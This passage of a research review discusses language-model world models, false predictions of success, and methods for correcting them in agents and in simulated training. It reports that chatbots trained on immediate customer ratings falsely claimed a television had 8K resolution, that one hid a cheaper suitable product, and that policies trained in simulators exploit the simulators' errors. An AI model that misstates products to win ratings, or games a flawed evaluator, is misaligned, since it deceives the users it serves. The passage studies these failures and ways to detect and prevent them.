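The clearest benefit was in FrozenLake, a game in which the player crosses a grid and loses by stepping into a hole. Looking ahead should help most in this kind of task, because one wrong move ends the game. GPT-5's success rate rose from 77% without the world model to 89% when it had the option of using it and 91% when it was told to use it. The published rates are consistent with 64 games, and GPT-5 used the optional world model in about 13 of them. The 12-point gain amounts to about eight extra wins. For simulation to explain all of them, it would have had to turn more than half of those 13 games from losses into wins, so some of the gain was probably luck.

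Qian and colleagues attribute the failures to three steps: deciding what to simulate and when, interpreting the result, and acting on it. In the agent tasks, agents commonly repeated the same actions or kept planning without making progress. GPT-4o labeled the causes, and its main label matched a person's in 82% of the 60 cases the researchers checked. Episodes with more simulations tended to fail more often, but this may be because agents simulate more when a task is hard.

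The researchers also found that agents often use a world model to confirm a single guess instead of comparing several. An exact copy of the environment can at least reveal that the guess was wrong. This practice would be particularly bad with a world model that misses failures, because the agent would get a favourable prediction for one action and have no other predictions to compare it with.

### Training a model to predict

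Training a model to predict the effects of its actions might also help it choose better actions later, even if it never consults a separate world model. Che and colleagues' experiments with mismatched observations and random rewards also tested this idea.

Che and colleagues compared models trained on true observations with models trained on mismatched ones in three settings: reinforcement learning in ALFWorld with a list of valid actions, reinforcement learning in ScienceWorld, and a different training method in ALFWorld. Training on mismatched observations lowered prediction accuracy by 15.3 to 61.6 percentage points, but lowered pass@1, the share of single attempts that succeed, by only 0.5 to 2.75 points.

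Those three comparisons leave out ALFWorld without a list of valid actions, where the mismatched version did better. The table includes that setting and covers only the reinforcement learning runs.

| Training | ALFWorld with action list | ALFWorld without list | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 0.02% | 0.7% |
| True observations | 37.3% | 9.0% | 1.7% |
| Mismatched observations | 34.6% | 14.5% | 1.1% |
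| Random rewards | 30.4% | 14.3% | 1.3% |

In ALFWorld with the list, training with true observations raised success by 25.8 points. Training with mismatched observations achieved 89% of that gain, and training with random rewards achieved 73%. Most of the improvement therefore came from something other than learning what actions do. In all the trained versions, the share of steps spent in repeated loops fell from 25% to between 2% and 3%, and the agent considered alternative actions more often. The small difference in ScienceWorld means little, because every version failed nearly every time.

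These results do not show that false predictions are harmless. The model in these tests did not choose actions by comparing predicted results, so a false prediction could not directly affect its choice. The mismatched observations were also wrong in many different ways and did not consistently show success. Training a version only on observations of successful actions would better test how overestimating success affects an agent.

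### Training inside a simulator

False predictions have a much more direct effect when they determine the rewards used in training. During planning, the agent executes an action and sees the real result, so a false prediction may waste only one step. In a simulated training environment, an action that should fail but is predicted to succeed earns a reward, and training makes the policy more likely to choose it again.

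*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) measured this in a walking robot. The researchers trained simulators, which were not language models, on 10,000 rows of recorded movement data that contained no falls. They trained policies inside the simulators and tested those policies in a physics program. Each simulator predicted a fall in at most one of 512 episodes (0.2%), but the policies fell in all 80 episodes in the physics program.

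The simulators also missed 88% to 100% of falls that were less than 0.2 seconds away, even when the researchers gave them the true movements up to that point. Training had led the policies into states 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than the states a working policy reached. The simulators were accurate on recordings they had not trained on, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem.

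Predicting too many failures did not help either. A version of the world model with five prediction networks predicted a fall in every episode. One policy trained in it stood still, and another fell every time.

Two recent surveys discuss how to detect such problems. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) recommends checking that a simulator ranks policies in the same order as reality. But a simulator can rank existing policies correctly and still overrate the next one, because training changes what the policy does. The survey therefore recommends also testing whether a policy can exploit the simulator's errors. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) adds that a simulator cannot certify a policy trained inside it, because the policy has been optimised against the same errors that the test should find.

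Language-model simulators carry the same risk. *EnvSimBench* warns that agents trained in inaccurate simulated environments would learn from corrupted rewards, but it tests the simulators' predictions, not agents trained in them. The warning applies to DynaWeb, where web agents practise, and to Ni and colleagues' simulated Diplomacy games, where a policy in training would get credit for some games it should have lost.

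### Feedback after simulated consequences

Training on simulated outcomes can also work better than training on feedback from people who have to guess the outcome. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate an assistant's replies, and training makes highly rated replies more likely. If a customer rates a shopping assistant before the product arrives, the assistant can get a high rating by making the product sound better than it is.

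Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in which the evaluator sees a simulated outcome before giving feedback. In their main experiment:

1. A customer wants a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and asks a chatbot about three options. The chatbot can see a table of their features, but the customer can't.
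2. The customer buys one of the options or nothing.
3. A world model simulates what happens next, including whether the purchase meets the requirement.
4. An evaluator compares this experience with one from another shop's chatbot, and the preference is used to train the chatbot.

Llama-3.1-70B simulated the customer and also served as the world model and the evaluator. The main results use Llama-2-7B as the chatbot. Liang and colleagues scored each conversation by its true utility to the customer: 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying an unsuitable product, and, for buying a suitable one, the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid.

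Training on immediate feedback produced an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but a true utility of −0.71. Training with simulated outcomes lowered the rating to 0.41 but raised true utility to 0.18. In one example, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback told a customer that a $1,010 television had 8K resolution, although the table did not specify its resolution, and the customer bought it. The chatbot trained with simulated outcomes recommended a $1,438 television that did have 8K resolution.

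The researchers then tested two versions of a newer chatbot, Llama-3-8B, with 200 people. Each participant rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
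| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

This is good evidence that the method worked in a simple shop, because the outcomes shown to participants did not depend on the simulator. Simulating the result of a web action would be harder than simulating whether a television has 8K resolution, because the result may depend on information stored on a server.

Simulated outcomes can also leave out information needed to judge the agent's actions. In one case, a chatbot trained with hindsight told a customer that only a $950 dishwasher had adjustable racks, although a $770 one had them too. The customer learned only about the product they bought, so the feedback could not penalise the chatbot for hiding the cheaper option.

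### If the simulator overrates the assistant's advice

Liang and colleagues' theoretical argument depends on where the prediction comes from. In simplified form, the two kinds of feedback are

$$V_{\text{immediate}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b^H(\cdot\mid z^H)}[U(s)],\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P^W(\cdot\mid z^W)}[U(s)]$$

where $U(s)$ is the customer's expected utility if the true situation is $s$. In immediate feedback, $s$ comes from the customer's beliefs $b^H$, which depend on their state of mind $z^H$ after the conversation. The assistant can raise this value by misleading them. In hindsight feedback, $s$ comes from the world model's prediction $P^W$, based on its own information $z^W$. If the world model's prompt leaves out the conversation, the assistant cannot change that prediction by what it writes.

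The prediction can still be wrong. Suppose none of the televisions has 8K resolution. If the assistant admits this, the customer buys nothing and the utility is 0. If it falsely claims that one has 8K, the customer buys it and the true utility is −1. Let $q$ be the simulator's false success rate, the probability that it shows this purchase as suitable. If a suitable purchase is worth 1, the false claim has an expected simulated value of

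$$q\times 1+(1-q)\times(-1)=2q-1$$

At $q=0.3$, the value is −0.4 and the feedback still favours the honest answer. The feedback reverses once $q$ passes 0.5, so at $q=0.7$, where the value is +0.4, training rewards the false claim. If the shop also had a suitable television that gave the customer a utility of 0.7, the false claim would score higher than honest advice only if $q$ were above 0.85. A moderately optimistic simulator can therefore still give useful feedback, as long as honest advice scores higher than false advice.

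More seriously, $q$ may be highest for the assistant's own mistakes. Leaving the conversation out of the prompt removes the influence of the assistant's words, but not the errors that the two models share. If both treat "resolution not specified" as 8K, the simulator will approve this false claim nearly every time, even if its average false success rate is low. Training would then reinforce the false claims that the simulator misses while removing the others.

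A search found no study that measures whether a simulator overrates advice from the model it runs on more than equally bad advice from a different model. In the closest test, Liang and colleagues replaced the large simulator with Llama-2-7B, the same model as the assistant.

| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Outcomes simulated by Llama-3.1-70B | 0.41 | 0.18 |
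| Outcomes simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

When the assistant's own model was the simulator, the assistant got higher ratings but was less useful, as would happen if the assistant and simulator shared errors. But the difference in utility is small enough to be due to chance, and the assistant's model was also much smaller and simulated outcomes less accurately. Its feedback was still far better than immediate feedback.

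To isolate shared errors, researchers could train the same assistant with two simulators, one using the assistant's own model and the other using a different model. Both simulators should be equally accurate on advice from other models. Researchers would also need to record each simulator's false success rate on the assistant's advice during training. If the rate rose only for the simulator using the assistant's own model, training would be exploiting errors that the assistant and that simulator share.

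## Methods for correcting false predictions of success

Prompting a world model to track the state can remove some false predictions, as it did for GPT-5.4's kitchen plans, but it cannot supply rules or facts the model lacks. Most other methods add outside information, such as records of real results, programs with fixed rules, training on failed actions, or a few real executions.

### Memory of real outcomes

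WorldEvolver, the system that made the soap bottle error, leaves the models' weights unchanged and adds to what the world model reads. One step goes like this:

1. The agent drafts an action.
2. WorldEvolver adds the five most similar past actions and their results to the world model's prompt, along with rules that it has written after earlier mistakes.
3. The world model predicts the result. If its confidence is high enough, the agent sees the prediction before making its final choice.
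4. The agent acts. WorldEvolver stores the real result and, if the prediction got a fact wrong, has a language model write a new rule.

Zhang and colleagues ask only for rules about what should have stayed the same, such as "Examining an object does not move it." These rules suit false successes, in which the world model predicts a change that never happens. But the world model's prompt applies each rule to every use of an action, and a pickup fails only in some cases, for example when the agent's hand is full. A useful rule would need a condition, such as "if the agent already holds something", and the prompt has no instruction to include one.

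The table shows how often Gemma-4-26B predicted the game's next message exactly with different parts of the memory.

| Memory | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| Rules only | 7.5% | 2.7% |
| Past results only | 47.2% | 34.7% |
| Both | 52.9% | 51.6% |

Past results account for most of the improvement. Exact matching overstates it because a model given real messages can copy their wording. In ALFWorld, a score for similarity in meaning rose much less, from 0.68 to 0.80.

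Searching by the wording of the action found a suitable past result more often than searching by state and action together (78% against 53% in ALFWorld). But searching by action alone ignores the state, which may be why it led the world model to a wrong prediction about the second soap bottle.

### Can a confidence threshold catch a confident false success?

WorldEvolver measures confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities that the world model gave to the $n$ tokens (words or pieces of words) of its prediction:

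$$q_t=\exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i\mid y_{<i},\text{prompt})\right)$$

If $q_t$ is below a threshold $\tau$, the agent does not see the prediction. The thresholds are very strict, between 0.999 and 0.999999.

Zhang and colleagues had a reason to filter. In a preliminary test, they gave an agent no predictions, noisy predictions or perfect ones, and compared its actions with a teacher's. Perfect predictions made the agent match the teacher more often, and noisy ones made it match less often than with no predictions at all. (An action that differed from the teacher's but also worked would count as wrong.)

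The filter itself helped in all eight combinations of agent design, model and game. These are averages over the two agent designs, where a task counts as solved if any of five attempts succeeds:

| Model and game | No world model | All predictions shown | Filtered predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B, ALFWorld | 25.0% | 24.6% | 26.9% |
| Gemma-4-26B, ScienceWorld | 43.3% | 47.8% | 51.1% |
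| GPT-5.4-mini, ALFWorld | 49.6% | 44.0% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, ScienceWorld | 62.8% | 62.2% | 63.3% |

For GPT-5.4-mini, the filter mostly undid harm caused by the predictions. The confidence intervals for filtered predictions and no world model overlap in every setting with both models, so none of the gains over using no world model is certain.

A threshold can catch a false success only if the model assigned noticeable probability to some other text. To pass a threshold of 0.99999, a 15-token prediction needs a total probability of at least 0.99985, so the filter would hide a predicted pickup with a probability of 0.9. At a threshold of 0.999, a 100-token prediction passes with a total probability of only 0.9, because the formula averages over the length.

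A probability threshold cannot stop a false prediction of success if the model assigns it a probability near 1. Memory may make such errors more common, because when it contains several similar commands that all worked, the model assigns a high probability to another "You pick up".

Confidence was a weak signal of accuracy in Zhang and colleagues' results. In ALFWorld the average confidence was 0.99, but the predictions scored only 0.76 on F1, a measure of word overlap with the real text. When two predictions differed in accuracy, the more confident one was more accurate 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

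The filter also let most predictions through. One Gemma agent in ALFWorld received a prediction at 17,867 steps. It had five attempts at each of 134 tasks, with at most 30 steps per attempt, so it could take at most 20,100 steps, and the filter hid no more than 11% of the predictions. The same calculation shows that the filter hid no more than 19% in any of the four Gemma settings. Only about half of the predictions matched the game exactly in the separate accuracy test, so many wrong ones must have passed the filter.

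When the world model predicts with low confidence that a pickup will succeed, the filter hides the prediction. This removes a misleading confirmation but doesn't warn the agent that the pickup may fail, so the agent may try it anyway. The filter also hides uncertain predictions of failure, which the agent could have used.

WorldEvolver is fairly cheap. A prediction with Gemma took 1.48 seconds, compared with 1.05 without memory.

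### Checking actions against explicit rules

Like WorldEvolver, WALL-E 2.0 learns rules from failed predictions, but Zhang and colleagues describe it as keeping its knowledge of transitions in symbolic form. A program can enforce a symbolic rule, whereas WorldEvolver's world model only reads its rules and may not follow them.

Song and Cai (2026), in *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models*, use a small trained model to check the language model's predictions. Their method, Hybrid-WM, outlines the plan using the small model's predictions of how actions change the state, then constrains the language model's predicted changes to match them. On four planning benchmarks with graph-structured environments, Hybrid-WM raised task success and reduced the spread of invented facts from one step to the next, with modest extra computation. The trained model can also miss failures. If its training data contained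 as few failed actions as the language model's, both might predict that the same impossible step would succeed.

*GAVEL* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) relies on fixed rules instead. The system plans household tasks for a simulated robot, and its world model is a program that stores rooms, objects and their relations as a graph. Each of nine basic actions has written preconditions. To grasp an object, for example, the robot must be near it and have a free gripper, and any container around the object must be open.

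A language model writes the plan, and a program applies it to a graph one action at a time until a precondition fails. Often the failed precondition determines the repair. If the robot is too far away, the program inserts a step to move closer, and if a container is closed, it inserts a step to open it. The program sends the plan back to the language model only if no such repair exists, with a limit of five calls. It also checks whether the final state meets the goal.

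To separate the benefit of repairing plans from the benefit of reporting errors, the researchers tested each on 100 long tasks:

| Method | Qwen3-4B success | Calls per task | Qwen3-8B success | Calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 21.8% | 1.0 | 41.2% | 1.0 |
| Program reports errors to the model | 55.4% | 3.4 | 76.4% | 2.7 |
| Program repairs the plan itself | 67.7% | 1.0 | 76.2% | 1.0 |
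| Both | 88.8% | 1.7 | 91.8% | 1.5 |

Stronger models also benefited from the program. On 100 instructions that each combined several tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 24.6% of the time alone and 99.2% with GAVEL. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 38.6% to 99.4%, and planning time hardly changed for either model. These are by far the largest gains of any method here, but the conditions were favourable because the test environment applied symbolic action rules much like the program's own. Neither the environment nor the program checked whether an arm could physically reach an object.

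### What a sound verifier guarantees

A sound verifier never accepts a plan that breaks its rules, but this guarantee covers only the world that the rules describe. Let $\mathrm{pre}(a)$ be the preconditions that the verifier has for action $a$, and $\hat{s}$ the facts it holds about the current state. Let $\mathrm{pre}^*(a)$ and $s^*$ be the real preconditions and the real state. The action is certain to be applicable in reality if

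$$\mathrm{pre}^*(a)\subseteq\mathrm{pre}(a)\subseteq\hat{s}\subseteq s^*$$

The verifier checks only whether its recorded facts satisfy its rules, so it can still accept an action that will fail. This can happen if the rules omit a real requirement. For example, a verifier for a rain jacket purchase might require an "Add to Cart" button and a chosen size but have no rule about stock. It would then accept a click that satisfies its rules, even if the shop rejects the click because the jacket is out of stock. It can also happen if a recorded fact is false, such as that the agent's hand is empty when it is holding a bottle. If the rules describe an action's effects incorrectly, they can create a false fact like this halfway through a plan.

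Rules can also be too strict. In ALFWorld, an agent can heat food without first putting it inside the microwave, so a verifier that required that step would reject an action that works.

GAVEL's remaining errors came mostly from its description of the task. On the 500 instructions with several tasks, it failed 38 times with Qwen3-8B. In 21 of these failures, it had extracted the wrong objects from the instruction, and only five plans contained an action that could not be executed. An agent on the open web would have more difficulty because no one has specified the preconditions for using every button.

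### Revising actions before execution

*World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (WAC) lets a web agent replace a poor set of candidate actions. The world model predicts the result of each candidate, and a judge scores it 0, 0.5 or 1 and explains the score. If at least one candidate reaches a threshold, the agent executes the best one. If none does, the policy receives the low-scoring actions with the judge's explanations and proposes new actions. If no candidate has reached the threshold after a fixed number of rounds, the agent executes the best one so far.

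The gains are small. On 233 tasks from VisualWebArena, a benchmark of tasks on test websites that require reading images, WAC completed 24.5%, compared with 22.7% for WebDreamer with the same model. On 300 tasks on live websites, it completed 16.0%, compared with 14.7%. Each difference is about four tasks. In a separate 56-task test, adding the revision loop to WebDreamer raised success from 32.1% to 33.9%, a difference of one task.

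The loop starts only when every candidate scores badly, so a single false prediction of success that scores well keeps it from starting. More rounds may also add false successes, because each new proposal is another chance for the judge to approve an action that will fail, as happened when GPT-4 judged its own proposals in Blocksworld.

### Training a model to predict failure and refuse

In *World Modelling Improves Language Model Agents*, Guo, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to write calls to software functions and predict what each call would return. Their method, DyMo, uses logs of past calls, including failed ones. In these tests, each returned result begins with either a pass or an error message, so the model can directly give the probability that a call will pass.

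At test time, the model writes $k$ possible calls, predicts the result of each, and makes the call with the highest predicted probability of success. In one version, it refuses the request unless that probability exceeds 0.92. This threshold suits the problem better than WorldEvolver's because it applies to the probability of success rather than to the model's certainty about its wording.

Guo and colleagues do not report a false success rate, but their table of predicted and actual results implies one. After supervised training, 29 of every 100 calls failed, and the model predicted that 3.6 of these would pass. Its false success rate was therefore about 12%. It also wrongly predicted failure for 4% of the calls that worked. The two errors nearly cancelled, which left a success inflation of less than one percentage point. (The table does not define its "positive" class. It must be failure,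 because 73% of this model's calls succeeded.)

The false success rate probably rose after reinforcement learning. As more calls succeeded, the model had fewer failures to learn from, and Guo and colleagues report a bias towards predicting success. They also report a true negative ratio below 50%, which they interpret as too many refusals. But "negative" probably means a failed call, in which case the model would have missed more than half of all failures, consistent with the bias. If it meant a successful call, the model would have rejected more than half of its working calls, which is hard to reconcile with a refusal rate of 24% when about 85% of its calls were correct.

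The refusal threshold helped, but it also blocked some calls that would have worked. With one candidate per request, about 94.5% of the calls the model made were correct. Together with the refusal rate, this implies that the threshold let through roughly 27% to 34% of the failing calls and blocked 15% to 18% of the working ones.

With 64 candidates, refusals fell to 13% and the accuracy of the remaining calls barely changed. This is a good result for DyMo, because choosing the candidate with the highest predicted chance of success could have favoured calls the model had overestimated. The candidates for a single request may have been too similar for selection to do much harm. Without refusals, increasing the candidates from one to 64 raised the share of correct calls from 84.3% to 88.4%. The extra candidates need no trial runs, which matters when a call makes a payment, but the model must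 generate each one and predict its result.

All of these tests used single calls, so they don't show how well DyMo would predict failures that depend on a long history.

### Rescaling predictions with real results

*Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (Yang, Sarwar and colleagues, 2026) trains agents that write programs for machine-learning competitions. Running a program to find its score can take far longer than writing it, so the paper's method, World Model RL (WMRL), uses an untrained copy of the agent's own model to predict most of the scores used as rewards.

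During training, the agent writes a group of solutions to each problem and learns from how they compare. WMRL runs the solutions in about 10% of the groups. For these it has both a predicted score $\hat{r}_j$ and a real score $r_j$, and it fits a function $f$ that never decreases:

$$\hat{f}=\arg\min_{f}\sum_j\big(f(\hat{r}_j)-r_j\big)^2$$

WMRL then replaces every predicted score $\hat{r}$ with $\hat{f}(\hat{r})$, and refits $\hat{f}$ at each training step. If solutions with a predicted score of 0.8 have an average real score of 0.5, the agent's reward for them becomes 0.5. WMRL also gives the groups with real scores more weight when the rescaled predictions are less accurate.

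The table gives the average ranking of the 9-billion-parameter agent on two sets of new problems, as a percentile of the real competition leaderboards.

| Rewards used in training | MLE-Dojo | DSBench | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real scores only | 18.8 | 31.2 | 1,174 |
| Predicted scores only | 16.1 | 28.0 | 330 |
| Both, uncorrected | 16.8 | 29.5 | – |
| Both, rescaled | 19.4 | 31.7 | – |
| Both, rescaled and reweighted | 21.6 | 32.8 | 349 |

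WMRL used less than a third of the computing time of training on real scores. It also did better, which is surprising because real scores contain no prediction error. Part of that advantage may be variation between training runs.

Yang and colleagues prove that an error shared by a whole group has no effect on training. If $b_i$ is the amount by which the world model overrates solution $i$, then apart from random noise,

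$$\hat{r}_i-\bar{\hat{r}}=(r_i-\bar{r})+(b_i-\bar{b})$$

where a bar marks the group average. If every $b_i$ is the same, the last term is zero. This is the training counterpart of the rain jacket example, where overrating every action equally did no harm.

Rescaling cannot separate two solutions with the same predicted score. Suppose the world model predicts a score of 0.8 for two programs, but one really scores 0.8 and the other crashes and scores 0. The fitted function might change both predictions to 0.4, which corrects the average but still gives the crashing program the same score as the working one. The proof that WMRL removes bias assumes that solutions with different real scores get different predictions on average, so it doesn't apply to a world model that predicts success for working and failing programs alike.

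### Running the top-rated proposals

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, correct false predictions of success by giving the world model new evidence. Their method, LM2LM, trains Qwen3.8-27B to propose changes to how small language models are built and trained. The world model, GPT-6 Sol, reads records of real experiments and predicts how much each proposal would help. This prediction is the main part of the reward.

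LM2LM starts with 100 experiments. At three points during training, it takes the current policy's proposals, runs some of those with the highest predicted gains, and adds the real results to the records. It uses 200 real experiments in all. Lin and colleagues estimate that running every proposal in a typical training run would cost more than $16 million. LM2LM cost about $40,000 for experiments and predictions, or about $56,000 including training.

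Running the top-rated proposals helps correct the overestimates that come from selecting proposals by their predicted success. Suppose 100 proposals are equally good and the prediction errors average zero, with a standard deviation of one. Five proposals picked at random would have an average error near zero, so their results would show no overall bias. The five with the highest predictions would be overrated by about two standard deviations on average. Reinforcement learning makes these top-rated proposals more common, so their real results correct the errors that would otherwise do the most harm.

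The researchers compared three ways of choosing the second hundred experiments. Gains are in thousandths of a bit per byte, a measure of how well the resulting language model predicts text.

| Second hundred experiments | Average real gain |
|---|---|
| Random, all before training | 14.8 |
| Random proposals from the current policy | 10.8 |
| Top-rated proposals from the current policy | 17.1 |

Surprisingly, random proposals from the current policy did worse than random experiments chosen in advance. Lin and colleagues suggest that selecting proposals at random can miss overrated proposals or add misleading records. Chance differences between training runs may also have contributed.

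The benefit of updating the records is clearer in the predictions themselves. With only the original 100 records, the gap between predicted and real reward grew to about 2.0 by step 96 of training, on a scale from −6 to 6. With updated records, the gap was 0.85 at step 96 and fell to 0.17 by step 128, after a fourth update. Updating also helped the world model rank proposals. Given two proposals for the same problem, the model with only the original records picked the better one 72% of the time early in training but only 37% at step 128, which is worse than guessing. With updates, it still picked the better one 61% of the time at step 128.

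The original world model predicted a reward of 0.7 to 1.25 for one change to an optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights, but the actual reward was −1.46. Without updates, the change grew from 30% to 79% of the policy's proposals for one family of models. After LM2LM ran the change and recorded the result, the change's share of proposals fell to 8%.

On new problems with conventional language models, which write text one token at a time, 39% of LM2LM's proposals still made the model worse. Top-rated sampling also mostly fails to correct underestimates, because a good proposal with a low predicted gain never gets a real test. For the same reason, the top-rated results are a poor basis for estimating how optimistic the world model is in general, which would require a random sample.

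### Which methods report false success?

| Method | Main results reported | Closest measure of false success |
|---|---|---|
| WorldEvolver | Prediction accuracy, task success | None |
| Hybrid-WM | Task success | Spread of invented facts |
| GAVEL | Task success | Remaining failures by cause |
| WAC | Task success | None |
| DyMo | Correct function calls | Predicted and actual passes, which imply a rate of about 12% before reinforcement learning |
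| WMRL | Competition ranking | None |
| LM2LM | Real gain of proposals | Predicted reward minus real reward |

None of the seven papers appears to report a false success rate under any name, and task success is a poor substitute. When Zhang and colleagues cleared WorldEvolver's memory before each ScienceWorld game, the share of exact predictions fell from 52% to 21%. In a similar test of planning, clearing the memory before each task lowered task success by only about one point. A correction could therefore remove many false predictions with little effect on task success, or raise task success without removing any.

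WorldEvolver could supply the missing figure with almost no extra work, because it already predicts the result of every action the agent executes and then reads the real result.
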